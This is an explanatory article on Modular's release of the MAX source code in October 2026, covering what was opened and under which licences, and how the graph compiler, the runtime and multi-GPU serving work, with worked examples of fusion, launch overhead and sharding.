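# Modular's release of the full MAX source code, October 2026

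## What Modular released and what each part does

MAX is Modular's framework for building, compiling and serving AI models on chips from several makers. Modular kept the core of MAX closed for more than two years, then published it on October 22, 2026. The core consists of the graph compiler, which turns a model into code for a particular chip; the runtime, which loads and runs that code; and the hardware backends, which support each family of CPUs and GPUs. Modular announced the release in *MAX is now source available and open to everyone* and put the code under a new MAX License, which allows commercial products without fees or royalties. The chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) had announced on July 29 that its purchase of Modular was complete.

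Modular published the code with release 26.7 of its software. An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU or one of Google's TPUs, whose design suits the arithmetic of AI models. In its summary of the release, Modular wrote that people who want to run MAX on an accelerator of their own can now read the working backends for NVIDIA, AMD and Apple Silicon chips and for CPUs, and model a new backend on them.

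Modular calls these parts "source available", not open source. An open-source licence meets the Open Source Definition, which rules out limits on who may use the code and for what. For example, it cannot bar a program's use in a business or in genetic research, according to a passage quoted in Fabbaloo's *The Open Source Community Continues to Criticize Prusa Research's OCL*. Anyone may read source-available code, but its licence can keep restrictions that an open-source licence could not. Under the MAX License, for instance, nobody may feed MAX to an AI system to produce a substitute for it. Modular fairly titles the main grant "Limited Source License" in the licence text, *MAX & Mojo Community License*.

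### Why a model needs software beneath it

A developer usually writes an AI model in Python as a series of operations on arrays of numbers, such as multiplying two matrices, rescaling the result and adding it to an earlier one. A GPU cannot run Python. It executes its own machine instructions in thousands of threads at once, and it is fast only if the numbers it needs are already in the right one of its several memories. So somebody has to write a kernel for every operation, a small program that carries out that operation on the chip. Other software then has to choose the kernels, order them, allocate memory for their results and start them.

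Kernels written for one chip often need changes to run on another. When Modular's engineers brought Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA language model, to Apple's GPUs, they found that those GPUs lack 64-bit atomic operations, which let many threads update the same number without overwriting each other's changes. Modular (2026) recorded in its July release notes that the engineers used a 32-bit version instead and replaced a 64-bit floating-point division with integer arithmetic. The layers beneath a model's Python code exist so that the people writing it don't have to deal with these differences.

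For most of the history of GPU computing, each chipmaker has supplied those layers for its own chips. The best-known example is CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. It consists of an extension of C++, a compiler and a large collection of libraries, and NVIDIA makes it only for its own hardware. AMD has a counterpart called ROCm. A company that has spent years tuning kernels in CUDA therefore has to port them before it can switch to AMD's chips.

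The programming language is probably a smaller obstacle to leaving CUDA than the software and habits built up around it. Peddie (2026), in *Qualcomm opens Mojo to challenge CUDA*, says NVIDIA's real advantage is 15 years of libraries, tools and developers' habits. He says CUDA is hard to leave because of cuDNN and CUTLASS in particular, NVIDIA's libraries of ready-made neural-network and matrix routines. ServeTheHome, in *Qualcomm Modular Open-Sourced at ModCon 2026* (2026), similarly points out that besides CUDA, NVIDIA has an entire stack for training models and for inference (running a trained model to produce output).

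Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM and the programming language Swift, founded Modular with Tim Davis, who had helped build Google's AI infrastructure. FOSS Force dates the founding to 2022. *ModCon 2026* (2026), a post from Modular's developer conference that August, describes the founding as a bet that AI "would not run on one kind of silicon forever". The company's aim, according to the post, is to let developers write a model once, run it on any accelerator, and choose hardware for its performance and price. *Announcing MAX Developer Edition Preview* (2024) had described a further goal, that organisations could plug in their own custom chips. While Modular's sale to Qualcomm was pending, Lattner restated the founding belief in a company announcement, saying that AI needs a more open and efficient software foundation that spans many kinds of hardware.

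In *The Modular Platform*, Modular's chief scientist, Abdul Dakkak (2026), located the problem "at the bottom" of the stack, where old software that works with only one vendor's chips adds complexity to every system above it that has to support several. Modular therefore rewrote the lower layers. According to its product page, MAX does not depend on CUDA, ROCm or PyTorch, a widely used framework for writing models, and the same code runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Apple chips. The kernels are written in Mojo, a systems language with Python-like syntax that Modular designed for this purpose.

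That is Modular's own description. The Apple example above suggests it means that the person who writes a model doesn't have to change the model when the chip changes, but someone at Modular or the chipmaker still has to write some code specific to that chip.

### One chat request, from the server to the chip

When someone types a question into a chatbot that runs on MAX, the question first reaches the serving layer, a web server that accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's interface. The server splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and queues the request for the model worker, the process that runs the model. The model is described in Python as a graph, a network of operations and the data that pass between them. The graph compiler has normally turned this graph into optimised code for the machine's chip before the question arrives. Where possible,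 it merges neighbouring operations into a single kernel (called fusion) so that intermediate results need not travel to memory and back. Once the request arrives, the runtime takes the compiled code, reserves memory and starts the kernels, which do the arithmetic. The hardware backend supplies the code and commands that an NVIDIA, AMD or Apple chip accepts. The model outputs a score for every possible next token. MAX picks one, the serving layer sends it to the user as text, and the model runs again for the next token until the answer is complete.

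According to the July release notes, an operator can cap the queue. Once it is full, the server immediately rejects new requests with the web's standard "too many requests" error rather than letting everyone wait. The worker stores results for earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new one. Modular now lets copies of a model running side by side share these results, so a user's second question can reuse work from the first even if a different copy answers it.

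The same notes contain an example of fusion. Many language models normalise certain vectors and then rotate them to encode each token's position in the text. The graph compiler could already merge these two steps into one GPU kernel. But it produced several separate kernels when a developer had asked for the normalisation in a more precise number format, because the conversion back to the less precise format came between the two steps. Modular changed the compiler to fuse this version too, with no change to the developer's Python.

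### The order in which the parts became public

Modular first released MAX on February 29, 2024, as a preview for Linux with three components. MAX Engine combined a compiler and a runtime, MAX Serving connected the engine to existing server software, and Mojo was the underlying programming language. The engine ran models from other frameworks, including PyTorch, on Intel, AMD and ARM CPUs, but did not yet support GPUs. It corresponds roughly to the part of today's MAX that stayed closed until October 2026.

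Modular began open-sourcing its code a month later. *The Next Big Step in Mojo🔥 Open Source* (2024), dated March 28, announced the release of the core modules of Mojo's standard library, the basic types and functions that any Mojo program uses. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the same day that the company also planned to release some of MAX's components under an open-source licence. The plan to open at least part of MAX therefore predates Qualcomm's ownership by more than two years.

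Most of the visible code followed in 2025. On May 6, with release 25.3, Modular (2025) opened the kernels, the full standard library and the serving library, and said it had now opened more than 450,000 lines in total. It believed this was the largest release of CPU and GPU kernels ever, which is hard to check. The only GPUs the post listed by name were NVIDIA's, from the older T4 to the H100. In August, Modular opened the Graph API, the Python interface for describing a model as a graph. Modular (2025) pointed out that AI coding assistants could now use its source as a reference when porting models. The whole Python interface was open by November 20, as Modular (2025) announced with release 25.7.

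That last step opened only the Python side of MAX, the code through which a program calls the compiler and addresses the chips. *Open-sourcing all of the MAX Python API*, a note on Modular's forum, lists new modules named "engine" and "driver", which could give the false impression that more was released. The graph compiler and the runtime remained closed for another eleven months. During that time a developer could rewrite a matrix multiplication, or the Python description of an entire model, but couldn't see how MAX joined the two. This was perhaps a nuisance for somebody tuning one model, but it was a much bigger gap for a chipmaker that wanted to add its own hardware, since the missing code was the code that targets a chip.

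In August 2026 Modular open-sourced the Mojo compiler and the tools around it, announcing the release in *Mojo🔥 is now open source!*, dated August 18. The Mojo compiler translates programs in the Mojo language, including MAX's kernels, into machine code. It is separate from the graph compiler, which works on whole models and decides how their operations fit together. Modular explained that opening Mojo had taken four years because a small, close team is best at finding the "soul" of a language, but it argued that such a team needs a wider community to escape an echo chamber. According to the post, anyone could now build Mojo from source, but people who customised MAX kernels or models still needed Modular's prebuilt copy of the Mojo compiler.

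The table sets out the sequence.

| Part | What it does | When Modular opened it | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mojo standard library | Basic types and functions for Mojo programs | Core modules March 28, 2024; in full May 6, 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Kernels | Carry out single operations on a chip | May 6, 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Serving library | Receives requests and returns answers | May 6, 2025 | Open source |
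| Models | Describe particular AI models for MAX | During 2025 | Open source |
| Graph API | Lets developers build a model's graph in Python | August 5, 2025 | Open source |
| Rest of the Python API | Gives Python programs access to the engine and the chips | By November 20, 2025 | Open source |
| Mojo compiler and tools | Turn Mojo programs into machine code | August 18, 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Graph compiler | Turns a model's graph into optimised code | October 22, 2026 | MAX License |
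| Runtime | Loads compiled code, manages memory, starts work | October 22, 2026 | MAX License |
| CPU and GPU backends | Generate code for, and talk to, each family of chips | October 22, 2026 | MAX License |

Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence that allows commercial use and includes a patent grant. Modular adds LLVM's exceptions, which, as Peddie explains, spare a company from carrying attribution notices into products it compiles with Mojo. Where the table lists only "open source", Modular used that term in its posts without naming a licence. The licence file or header that comes with each component determines which licence applies, and the October terms leave all rights under those separate licences intact. In a copy of MAX, the kernels at the bottom and the serving code at the top are therefore open source, but the compiler and runtime between them are not.

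### The plugins that Modular has not yet published

Modular has published the MAX source code for CPUs and GPUs, but not yet for the plugins that let MAX run on other kinds of accelerators, though it wrote on October 22 that "the complete MAX source code is now publicly available". Each plugin contains the code for one kind of hardware. At the August conference, Modular had announced support for four of these accelerators: AWS Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 and Dragonfly. In the summary of release 26.7, it promised source for the plugins "in the coming months" and named Dragonfly and TPU as examples. It did not mention Trainium or the Cloud AI 100, so it is unclear whether the promise covers them.

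There was no sign of the plugin source by late November. *MAX nightly* (2026), the notes for a development version from October 26, lists many changes to models, server and kernels but no plugin code for either chip. Plushcap's *Modular Blog*, an outside index of the company's posts, showed one new post between the October announcements and November 23, about a meeting of LLVM developers. This is fairly weak evidence, because Modular could add the code to its public repository without announcing it in a post. A month is also well within "the coming months". Until the source appears, makers of TPU-like chips can study only the CPU and GPU backends in the published code, and CPUs and GPUs work quite differently from their chips.

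## How the graph compiler turns a model into chip code

The graph compiler takes a model's graph and a package of Mojo kernels, and produces a file in Modular's own executable format, which the runtime loads. Boulala (2025) described this process in *MAX's JIT Graph Compiler*, presented at the LLVM Developers' Meeting a year before Modular published the source. "JIT" stands for "just in time". MAX ships its kernels as a package instead of finished machine code, and compiles the ones a model needs when someone loads that model on a particular machine.

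### From Python to a graph

A developer builds the graph in Python, one operation at a time. A short example in Modular's documentation has a single operation, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The developer declares an input of five numbers on the CPU, applies ReLU to it and marks the result as the graph's output. At this point, the variables stand for values that won't exist until MAX has compiled and run the graph, so the developer can't print an intermediate result to find out where a model goes wrong. Further calls compile the graph and load the compiled model, which turns 1, −2, 3, −4, 5 into 1, 0, 3, 0, 5.

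MAX has an interface that looks like PyTorch, where each operation normally runs as soon as Python reaches it. In *MAX 26.1*, a thread on Modular's forum, a Modular employee explained that this interface also builds a graph behind the scenes and uses the same Mojo kernels as a compiled model. The results should be "roughly the same", though the two may fuse operations differently. PyTorch's compiler derives a graph from ordinary Python code, whereas MAX makes the developer construct it more explicitly. Loops and branches take extra work, because the developer must write them with MAX's dedicated graph operations to keep the graph from breaking into separate pieces.

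The compiler also has to check that the operations fit together without knowing every size in advance. The number of tokens in a prompt, for instance, changes with each request. A dimension in a MAX graph can therefore be a name instead of a number, and the compiler does algebra on these names. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix gives an M × N matrix for any values of M, K and N, provided that K is the same in both. According to *The difference between the rmo dialect and the mo dialect*, another thread on Modular's forum, the compiler turns the conditions on shapes into checks that run with the model, and can usually simplify these away before the model runs.

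MAX used to convert the two inputs of a matrix multiplication to a common number format if they differed. Modular removed this conversion in the development version of October 26, 2026. MAX now raises an error when the formats differ, unless the developer has chosen a format for the result. This will break some existing model code, but automatic conversion can reduce speed or precision without anyone noticing.

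### The levels between the graph and machine code

MLIR, which Modular (2025) calls the foundation of both Mojo and the graph compiler, is an open-source toolkit for building compilers. It lets a compiler rewrite a program through a series of intermediate languages, or dialects, each a little closer to the machine. Having several dialects helps because some improvements are easy to make only at a certain level. For example, a compiler can easily detect a redundant matrix multiplication while the program still contains an operation with that name, but is unlikely to detect it once the operation has been translated into thousands of loads, multiplications and additions.

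MAX takes a model through four dialects and then writes the executable file.

| Level | What the model consists of | What the compiler does there |
|---|---|---|
| RMO, "relaxed" operators | Operations with loose rules about shapes | Translates them into MO's stricter operations |
| MO, Modular operators | 135 basic operations on tensors (arrays of numbers) | Works out shapes, simplifies, computes constants in advance |
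| MOGG, graph generators | Kernels, with small functions attached to them | Fuses operations |
| MGP, glue primitives | Steps for the runtime, such as kernel calls | Plans memory, moves repeated work to start-up |
| MEF, executable format | A file for the runtime | Nothing further |

MO has few operations and strict rules, which make it easy for the compiler to optimise but tedious for people to write. In Boulala's main example, a program adds a single number, the bias, to every element of a matrix. MO needs two operations for this, one to stretch the number to the matrix's shape and another to add the two. RMO is meant for people to use, so its operations expand into such combinations automatically.

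A graph normally fixes the order of two operations only if one needs the other's result. This is a problem when an operation overwrites memory, because another operation may need to read the old contents first. MO handles this with tensors that the graph marks as changeable and with "chains", which are extra values passed from one operation to the next to set their order.

At the MGP level, the program has two parts, one that runs once at start-up and one that runs for every request. If a calculation gives the same answer every time, the compiler can move it to the start-up part. Boulala calls this "runtime constant folding". At this level, the compiler also plans how operations will share memory.

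According to the forum thread on RMO and MO, Modular used C++ for the code that works on these dialects, so a developer can change the Mojo kernels without changing the C++.

### Adding an operation without rebuilding the compiler

The abstract of Boulala's LLVM talk, *Modular MAX's JIT Graph Compiler* (2025), calls the design "kernel-first" and presents it as an answer to a common problem with deep-learning compilers, that adding an operation often means modifying and rebuilding the compiler or learning a separate small language. Researchers keep inventing operations, so the problem recurs with many new models. Boulala argued that no finite set of operations, and no single programming model, can reliably meet all the needs of deep learning. Modular therefore made the compiler easy to extend from outside.

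According to Mojo's *@extensibility.register*, a developer adds an operation by writing a Mojo structure with an `execute()` function, which performs the operation, and optionally a `shape()` function. A line above the structure registers it under the operation's name. The developer then adds the operation to a graph and passes the graph and the new kernel package to the compiler, which needs no changes.

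The graph compiler, a C++ program, can work with Mojo code that didn't exist when Modular built it because Mojo's own compiler first translates the source into LIT, an MLIR dialect that covers the whole language. The graph compiler inspects the kernel in this form, before settings such as the number format have definite values. It finds the kernel's registered name, its inputs and outputs, whether the author has allowed fusion, and whether the kernel works on one element at a time, only presents existing data in a different shape, or does something else. It then uses these facts to construct a MOGG kernel that mirrors the Mojo one. It needs only the kernel's signature, which declares the inputs and outputs, and doesn't analyse the code inside.

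A new operation appears in the graph as `mo.custom`, a general-purpose operator that carries the kernel's name. A developer can similarly add a data type as `mo.opaque`. The compiler passes values of that type along without any information about their contents.

Modular registers its own operations by the same mechanism, according to its *builtin_kernels*, so developers can use them as worked examples. The package has 16 modules. Most cover general operations such as convolution or matrix multiplication, but one is for an attention method in the model Kimi K3 and another is for one in MiniMax-M3. These two modules are good evidence that the design can handle unusual operations from new models, although somebody had to write a kernel for each.

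In the October 26 development version, Modular added a check that runs when a custom kernel package loads. If a kernel is badly registered or doesn't match its call, MAX now gives a specific error with the file, line and column of the faulty Mojo code. Before, a misplaced argument might not cause an error until MAX used the kernel to generate code that the author had never seen and then tried to compile it. The check covers how the kernel connects to the graph, so a kernel with a correct signature and wrong arithmetic will presumably still pass.

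### Choosing and specialising a kernel

An operation may have several kernels, and the compiler has to select one for each device. Modular's *register*, a page of the developer documentation, gives the rules. Developers can restrict a kernel to certain devices, such as CPUs, accelerators or particular generations of NVIDIA GPU. The compiler first discards the kernels that don't apply to the device. If any of the remaining kernels come from the user, it then discards Modular's own. Finally, it picks the most specific kernel, the one whose set of devices is a strict subset of every other candidate's. For example, NVIDIA's B200 matches both a kernel for all accelerators and a kernel for two recent NVIDIA architectures, so the compiler picks the second.

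Sometimes no kernel is the most specific. For example, one kernel might cover all NVIDIA GPUs and another might cover the B200 and a single AMD chip. Neither set of chips contains the other, so the compiler stops with an error when compiling for a B200, and the developer has to narrow one of the kernels or write a third for the B200.

The compiler's preference for users' kernels could surprise developers. If a developer registers a simple matrix-multiplication kernel for all accelerators, it replaces every one that Modular has tuned for particular GPUs, because the compiler discards built-in kernels before it compares kernels by how specific they are. A developer who wants to replace a kernel on only one chip can name that chip when registering the replacement.

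The graph compiler then passes the target chip and any sizes it has already worked out to the Mojo compiler, which specialises the kernel for them. A kernel can contain separate branches for different chips, and the Mojo compiler keeps only the branch that applies. According to the *MAX 26.1* thread, neither compiler generally tries out variants or estimates their performance at this stage. Modular tunes its kernels beforehand for particular chips and sizes. This makes compilation more predictable, but performance on an unusual size depends on whether anyone has tuned for it.

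If no kernel exists for a device, compilation fails. According to the same thread, several people had asked for a slow but general kernel as a fallback, and Modular was open to the idea but hadn't built it. Developers can write their own fallback or call a chipmaker's library, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS.

### What fusion saves

Boulala's example multiplies two matrices A and B, adds a bias b and applies ReLU:

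output = max(0, A × B + b)

Without fusion, this takes three kernels. The first writes the product to memory. The second reads it back, adds the bias and writes the sum. The third reads the sum, applies ReLU and writes the output.

In the fused version, the compiler packs the bias addition and ReLU into a small function and attaches it to the multiplication kernel. When the kernel finishes some elements of the product, it passes their values and positions to this function instead of storing them. The function loads the bias, adds it, applies ReLU and stores the result. Because the Mojo compiler copies the function's code directly into the kernel, the intermediate values never have to go to main memory. The graph compiler also avoids building a full-sized matrix from the bias by changing only the description of how to step through the data, so that every position leads to the same number.

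As an illustration, an output with 4096 rows and 4096 columns of 16-bit numbers has 16.8 million elements and takes up 33.5 MB.

| Operation | Memory traffic, separate kernels | Memory traffic, fused |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | One write: 33.5 MB | None |
| Bias | One read, one write: 67.1 MB | None |
| ReLU | One read, one write: 67.1 MB | One write: 33.5 MB |
| Total | 168 MB | 33.5 MB |

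The table leaves out reading A, B and the bias, which both versions have to do. It also assumes that every intermediate result goes to main memory, though a chip with a large cache might keep part of it in the cache.

Fusion removes four-fifths of this traffic, but the program speeds up by less than a factor of five because it still has to do the arithmetic. On a chip that moves 3 trillion bytes and performs 500 trillion arithmetic operations per second, moving the 134 MB that fusion saves would take about 45 microseconds. If A has 4096 columns, the multiplication needs about 137 billion operations, or 275 microseconds, so fusion saves a useful but modest share of the total time. If A has only 256 columns, the multiplication takes about 17 microseconds, which is less than the time fusion saves.

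The compiler can attach work before a kernel as well as after it, and can merge chains of simple operations that contain no large kernel. It can't reorganise a kernel's internals, because it uses only the kernel's signature. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, runs much faster if a single kernel performs its matrix multiplications and the normalisation between them. People write such kernels for MAX by hand. MAX's built-in package has a module for attention and another, `mega_ffn`, for a large fused block used in models that divide their work among "experts".

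### How MAX differs from XLA

XLA is the compiler behind Google's JAX and can also compile TensorFlow models. It represents a model in a fixed set of operations, called HLO, and generates most of the kernels itself. In the forum thread on RMO and MO, a user asked whether MAX was closer to XLA or to Inductor, the part of PyTorch that generates kernels in a language called Triton. Modular replied that it is "a bit in between the two". People write MAX's kernels by hand, and the compiler fuses them into new kernels, but it does less kernel generation than XLA. Modular likes to think of the graph compiler as "infrastructure for kernel authors".

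MO and XLA both have a fixed set of operations. XLA also accepts outside code through custom calls, so a developer doesn't always have to rebuild XLA to add an operation. The more important difference is whether the compiler can fuse the added operation with others. XLA generally treats a custom call as opaque and can't merge neighbouring operations into it. PyTorch has a similar limit. A comment in the source code of vLLM, an open-source inference server, advises developers to unwrap opaque custom operations where possible because compiling them separately doesn't fuse them with others. MAX can fuse a custom operation on the same terms as a built-in one, because fusion depends on the kernel's signature and not on what the operation means.

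Boulala presented the choice as a spectrum between kernels written by people and kernels generated by a compiler. Handwritten kernels can reach the hardware's limits, compile fast and behave predictably, but they cover few cases, and the work doesn't scale. Generated kernels cover far more cases, but the programs are slower, behave unpredictably and sometimes take a long time to compile. This is one designer's view and not a measurement, and XLA's developers might well dispute "subpar performance" as a description of the compiler end. But the trade-off seems right. A model that uses only common operations probably gains little from being able to add new kernels to MAX, while a team with an unusual attention method gains more if someone on it can write the kernel.

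### Compile time and the model cache

In October 2025, Modular was partway through changing the graph compiler to write each fused kernel out as Mojo source. Boulala's slides show the resulting Mojo function for the example above, which a developer can read, debug or modify. The Mojo compiler then turns the source into machine code. According to a conference poster by Modular (2025), the compiler keeps CPU and GPU code together in one MLIR program, then splits the kernels up for the last stage so that they compile faster.

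Compiling this late lets MAX specialise the code for the chip, but whoever loads the model for the first time has to wait. The wait is longer for large models because they repeat the same block many times. Modular's documentation gives the example of a transformer layer that appears 62 times. If the developer wraps the layer in a "subgraph", the compiler processes it once, which Modular says can cut compile time "by 50x or more". A 50-fold cut would be near the limit in this example, since compiling one copy instead of 62 can save at most a factor of 62, and only if the layers account for nearly all the work. However, the compiler can't fuse operations across the subgraph's edge or share memory between inside and outside, so Modular expects slightly higher peak memory use and perhaps a marginal loss of speed.

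MAX also caches compiled models and the intermediate results of the graph and Mojo compilers, so a change in one place doesn't always mean recompiling everything. An operator can fill the cache before putting a model into service by running `max warm-cache`.

MAX caches compiled models. It computes a key from the contents of what goes into a model, and if the key matches an earlier one, it reuses the earlier result. Until July 2026, this key left out most of the kernel code. Modular's *MAX Nightly 26.5.0.dev2026071500* (2026) disclosed that it covered the two built-in kernel packages but not the packages they import, such as `linalg` and `nn`. The imported packages contain much of the arithmetic, while the built-in ones largely connect the names of operations to kernels in the imported packages. A developer could therefore rewrite the matrix multiplication in `linalg`, rebuild it, run the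 model and get the old compiled version with no warning.

The bug was most likely to mislead people comparing two versions of a kernel, a case that Modular's note mentions. They might have timed the old kernel twice and concluded that their change made no difference. People who suspected the problem could avoid it by clearing the cache by hand. Since the fix, the cache key has covered every compiled Mojo package on the import path. This probably causes some unnecessary recompiling when there's a change to a package the model doesn't use, but a slow start is much better than a wrong benchmark. Kernel comparisons from before the July 15 build may be wrong if the cache wasn't cleared between runs.

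### What developers can now read and change

While the graph compiler was closed, outsiders could see little of what happened between the Python code and the kernels. They could print a graph as MLIR, but only as it was before the graph compiler ran. A debugging setting traced graph errors back to the Python code. Modular had other tools for observing the later stages, but the staff member in the *MAX 26.1* thread wasn't sure how many were available outside the company.

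With the C++ source of the graph compiler, a developer can now follow a model through every level and find the rule that determined how it was compiled. For example, the normalisation and rotation steps once failed to fuse. A user who ran into this in the spring could have written a combined kernel by hand, but only Modular could correct the compiler. Today the user could find the condition that blocked the fusion and change it.

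With the source, developers can also add rules to the compiler that describe what a new operation does mathematically. The compiler can already fuse custom kernels, but it has no information about their mathematics. For example, if a custom operation undoes itself when applied twice, the compiler can't remove the redundant pair. Adding a rule for that requires changing the compiler's C++ code and rebuilding it, so the promise of "no rebuilds" applies to kernels but not to changes like this.

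Teams may also have to keep such changes in a private copy for a while. Modular is accepting outside contributions to MAX "starting with bug fixes and expanding over time", and a new fusion rule is arguably a feature rather than a bug fix. A team that adds one would then have to maintain it through each release, and Modular's staff acknowledged in the *MAX 26.1* thread that the compiler's kernel interfaces still change from time to time. For most teams, writing a custom kernel will still be less work. The compiler's source will be more useful to chipmakers and to teams that need to find out why a model compiled badly.

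## How the runtime executes a model and serves requests

The runtime loads the executable file that the graph compiler produced, along with the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It then runs the model on batches of requests that the serving layer puts together.

### Loading weights and finding memory

A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has 16 GB of weights. Copying them from the CPU to an accelerator over a 64 GB per second link takes a quarter of a second. If the accelerator has a memory bandwidth of 8 TB per second, it can read them from its own memory in 2 milliseconds. (These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of MAX.) It therefore makes sense to copy the weights once, when the model loads, and keep them on the accelerator.

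Smaller amounts of data, such as the tokens of a new prompt, still cross the link all the time. An operating system can normally move parts of a program's memory to disk, so the accelerator can't safely read it on its own. According to Modular's *DeviceContext* documentation page, the runtime can allocate "pinned" memory, which has to stay in RAM. The accelerator can copy from this memory without relying on the CPU. Pinning too much memory can slow down the machine, because it leaves less for other processes.

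Running out of memory on the accelerator is a bigger problem, and it can happen even when plenty is free. Suppose a GPU has 10 GB free in five separate gaps of 2 GB. A request for a single 4 GB block fails because no gap is large enough. An allocator that uses virtual memory can map several gaps to one continuous range of addresses, so the request succeeds. The July release made such an allocator the default on NVIDIA GPUs and added an optional version for AMD's MI300 series, according to Modular's release notes, *MAX v26.5*. Before that, NVIDIA users had a setting to turn it on, but the setting did nothing and gave no warning. Anyone who tried it and still ran out of memory might have wrongly concluded that the new allocator didn't help.

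### Putting kernels in a queue

The CPU adds kernels, copies and memory allocations to a stream, a queue that the accelerator works through in order. The CPU carries on with other work, including launching more kernels, without waiting for earlier ones to finish. When it needs a result, it calls `synchronize()`, which waits until the accelerator has finished everything in the stream.

An accelerator can work on several streams at once, which is useful when two pieces of work don't depend on each other. Some language models, for example, send each token through a few specialised "experts" and also through one expert that all tokens share. MAX can run the shared expert on a side stream while the specialised experts run on the main stream.

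If one stream needs a result from another, the program has to record an event in the stream that produces the result, after the step that produces it, and make the other stream wait for that event. MAX used to synchronise automatically when a program moved a buffer (a block of memory) between two streams on the same device. Modular removed this in the development version of October 26, so developers now have to supply the event themselves. The change avoids unnecessary waiting, but makes it easier to wait for the wrong event and read a buffer too early.

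On the CPU, a library called AsyncRT runs the runtime's tasks on a group of worker threads. Modular's *asyncrt* lists a function that assigns each device a preferred worker thread. According to Modular's *Context*, programs that use MAX from C get one thread by default for each physical processor in the machine's first socket, so on a server with two sockets the default number of threads is half the number of physical processors.

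### When launching kernels takes too long

To produce one token for one user, the accelerator has to read all of the model's weights, which takes at least 2 ms for the 8-billion-parameter model. Suppose that the model needs 320 kernels per token and that the CPU takes 5 microseconds to launch each one, for a total of 1.6 ms. If the accelerator sat idle during every launch, a token would take 3.6 ms instead of 2 ms, and the speed would drop from 500 tokens per second to about 280. The assumed launch time is realistic, since *What is a CUDA Graph?*, by the cloud company Modal, puts each launch "on the order of microseconds".

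Much of this time is usually hidden, because the CPU launches later kernels while the accelerator is still running earlier ones. The average kernel in the example runs for 6.25 microseconds, slightly longer than a launch takes, so the CPU can just keep up. But if four GPUs share the model, each reads only a quarter of the weights, and the average kernel takes about 1.6 microseconds, so the CPU falls behind. Even with a separate thread launching kernels for each GPU, the launches still take 1.6 ms per token, while reading the weights takes only 0.5 ms. Adding GPUs would barely help unless launching took less time.

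### Recording the launches and replaying them

MAX can avoid most of this overhead with a device graph. A device graph is a recording of work for a particular device, whereas the model's graph in the previous section describes the mathematics. Modular's *device_graph* defines a device graph as a reusable sequence of operations such as kernel launches, memory copies and memory fills. In the example, the CPU would submit one recording per token instead of 320 separate launches.

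To record a graph, a program adds operations one by one and lists the earlier operations that must finish before each can start. The chipmaker's driver then prepares the whole sequence, which the program can replay repeatedly. Modular's *DeviceGraph* also describes a cache. If a program requests a graph with inputs equivalent to earlier ones, MAX returns the existing graph without recording it again. Each graph takes up working memory on the device, so release 26.3 added a way to discard graphs that a program no longer needs.

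The drawback is that a replay does exactly what the recording did. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors* gives a PyTorch example of a function that adds two numbers when a counter is even and subtracts them when it is odd. If the program records the function while the counter is even, every replay adds, because the Python code that checks the counter no longer runs. When the counter is odd, the output is wrong and no error message appears. MAX's `--debug-verify-replay` option is meant to find such problems by checking the normal launches before a replay. Modular intends it only for debugging.

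Device graphs suit token generation because the model performs nearly the same operations at every step. Prompts are harder because their lengths vary. According to Modular's *MAX v26.3*, MAX turns recording on automatically when it serves certain large models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, but not on machines that only process prompts. The difference between the two tasks is probably the reason.

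Even with a device graph, the CPU may have to launch the step that picks the next token from the model's scores. In release 26.5, Modular added an experimental option that includes this step in the recording if it always picks the highest-scoring token. The option supported only the Nemotron-H models at first. It too had no effect when set on the server's command line, until Modular fixed a bug that dropped it before it reached the process that runs the model.

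Device graphs work only on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. Trying to create one on an Apple GPU or a CPU causes an error. For Apple GPUs, Modular instead reduced launch overhead by grouping consecutive kernel launches before handing them to the GPU. This probably saves less time than a device graph would, because the CPU still has to issue every launch for every token.

MAX also has two versions of the code that controls devices, which Modular calls "legacy" and "HAL" (presumably for "hardware abstraction layer"). HAL can't record launches and ignores stream priorities, so fast token generation still depends on the legacy version. People reading the new source would benefit from checking which version their build uses.

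### Splitting a model across several devices

Some models are too large for one GPU, and others run faster on several. Release 26.3 introduced a sharding API, a Python interface for dividing a model's tensors among devices. The developer arranges the devices in a grid, called a device mesh, and chooses one of three placements for each tensor along each axis of the grid:

- **Replicated:** every device has a full copy.
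- **Sharded:** each device has a different slice.
- **Partial:** each device has a full-sized tensor, and the true value is the sum of them all.

Matrix multiplication shows why the third option is necessary. Suppose two GPUs have to compute Y = XW. If each GPU has a full copy of X and half the columns of W, each can compute half the columns of Y, so Y is sharded. If instead each GPU has half the rows of W and the matching columns of X, then

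Y = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂

and each GPU can compute only one of the two terms. For example, if X is the row (1, 2) and W is the column (3, 4), one GPU gets 1 × 3 = 3 and the other gets 2 × 4 = 8. Neither has the answer, 11, until they add their results. The operation that does this and gives every GPU the total is called an all-reduce.

Many operations give the wrong answer when applied to partial sums. If two GPUs hold 3 and −8, the true value is −5, and ReLU should turn it into 0. Applying ReLU on each GPU first would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. MAX therefore has rules for each kind of operation that work out the placement of the output, rearrange the inputs if necessary, or stop with an error.

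Good placements reduce communication between the GPUs. Many language models contain a block with two matrix multiplications and a function such as ReLU between them. If the developer splits the first matrix by columns and the second by rows, ReLU works on complete values and the GPUs need only one all-reduce, at the end. In a mesh with two axes, eight GPUs could, for example, form two rows of four, with each row holding a full copy of the model and answering different requests. Each all-reduce then involves four GPUs instead of eight.

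As of release 26.3, Modular had converted only one model, a version of Google's Gemma 3, to run on several GPUs through this interface, and warned that the interface might change. MAX could already run other models on several GPUs through older code. By release 26.5, models written in the newer style also split their weights inside the compiled graph instead of in separate steps beforehand. This saved about 10 GiB per GPU for one configuration of DeepSeek-V3.

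Device graphs also work across several GPUs. MAX records one graph for each device and replays them together.

### Running requests in batches

The serving layer uses the accelerator much more efficiently by handling many users at once. In the example, the accelerator reads 16 GB of weights to produce one token for one user. It can use the same read to produce tokens for other users, so generating one token for each of 32 users doesn't require reading the weights 32 times.

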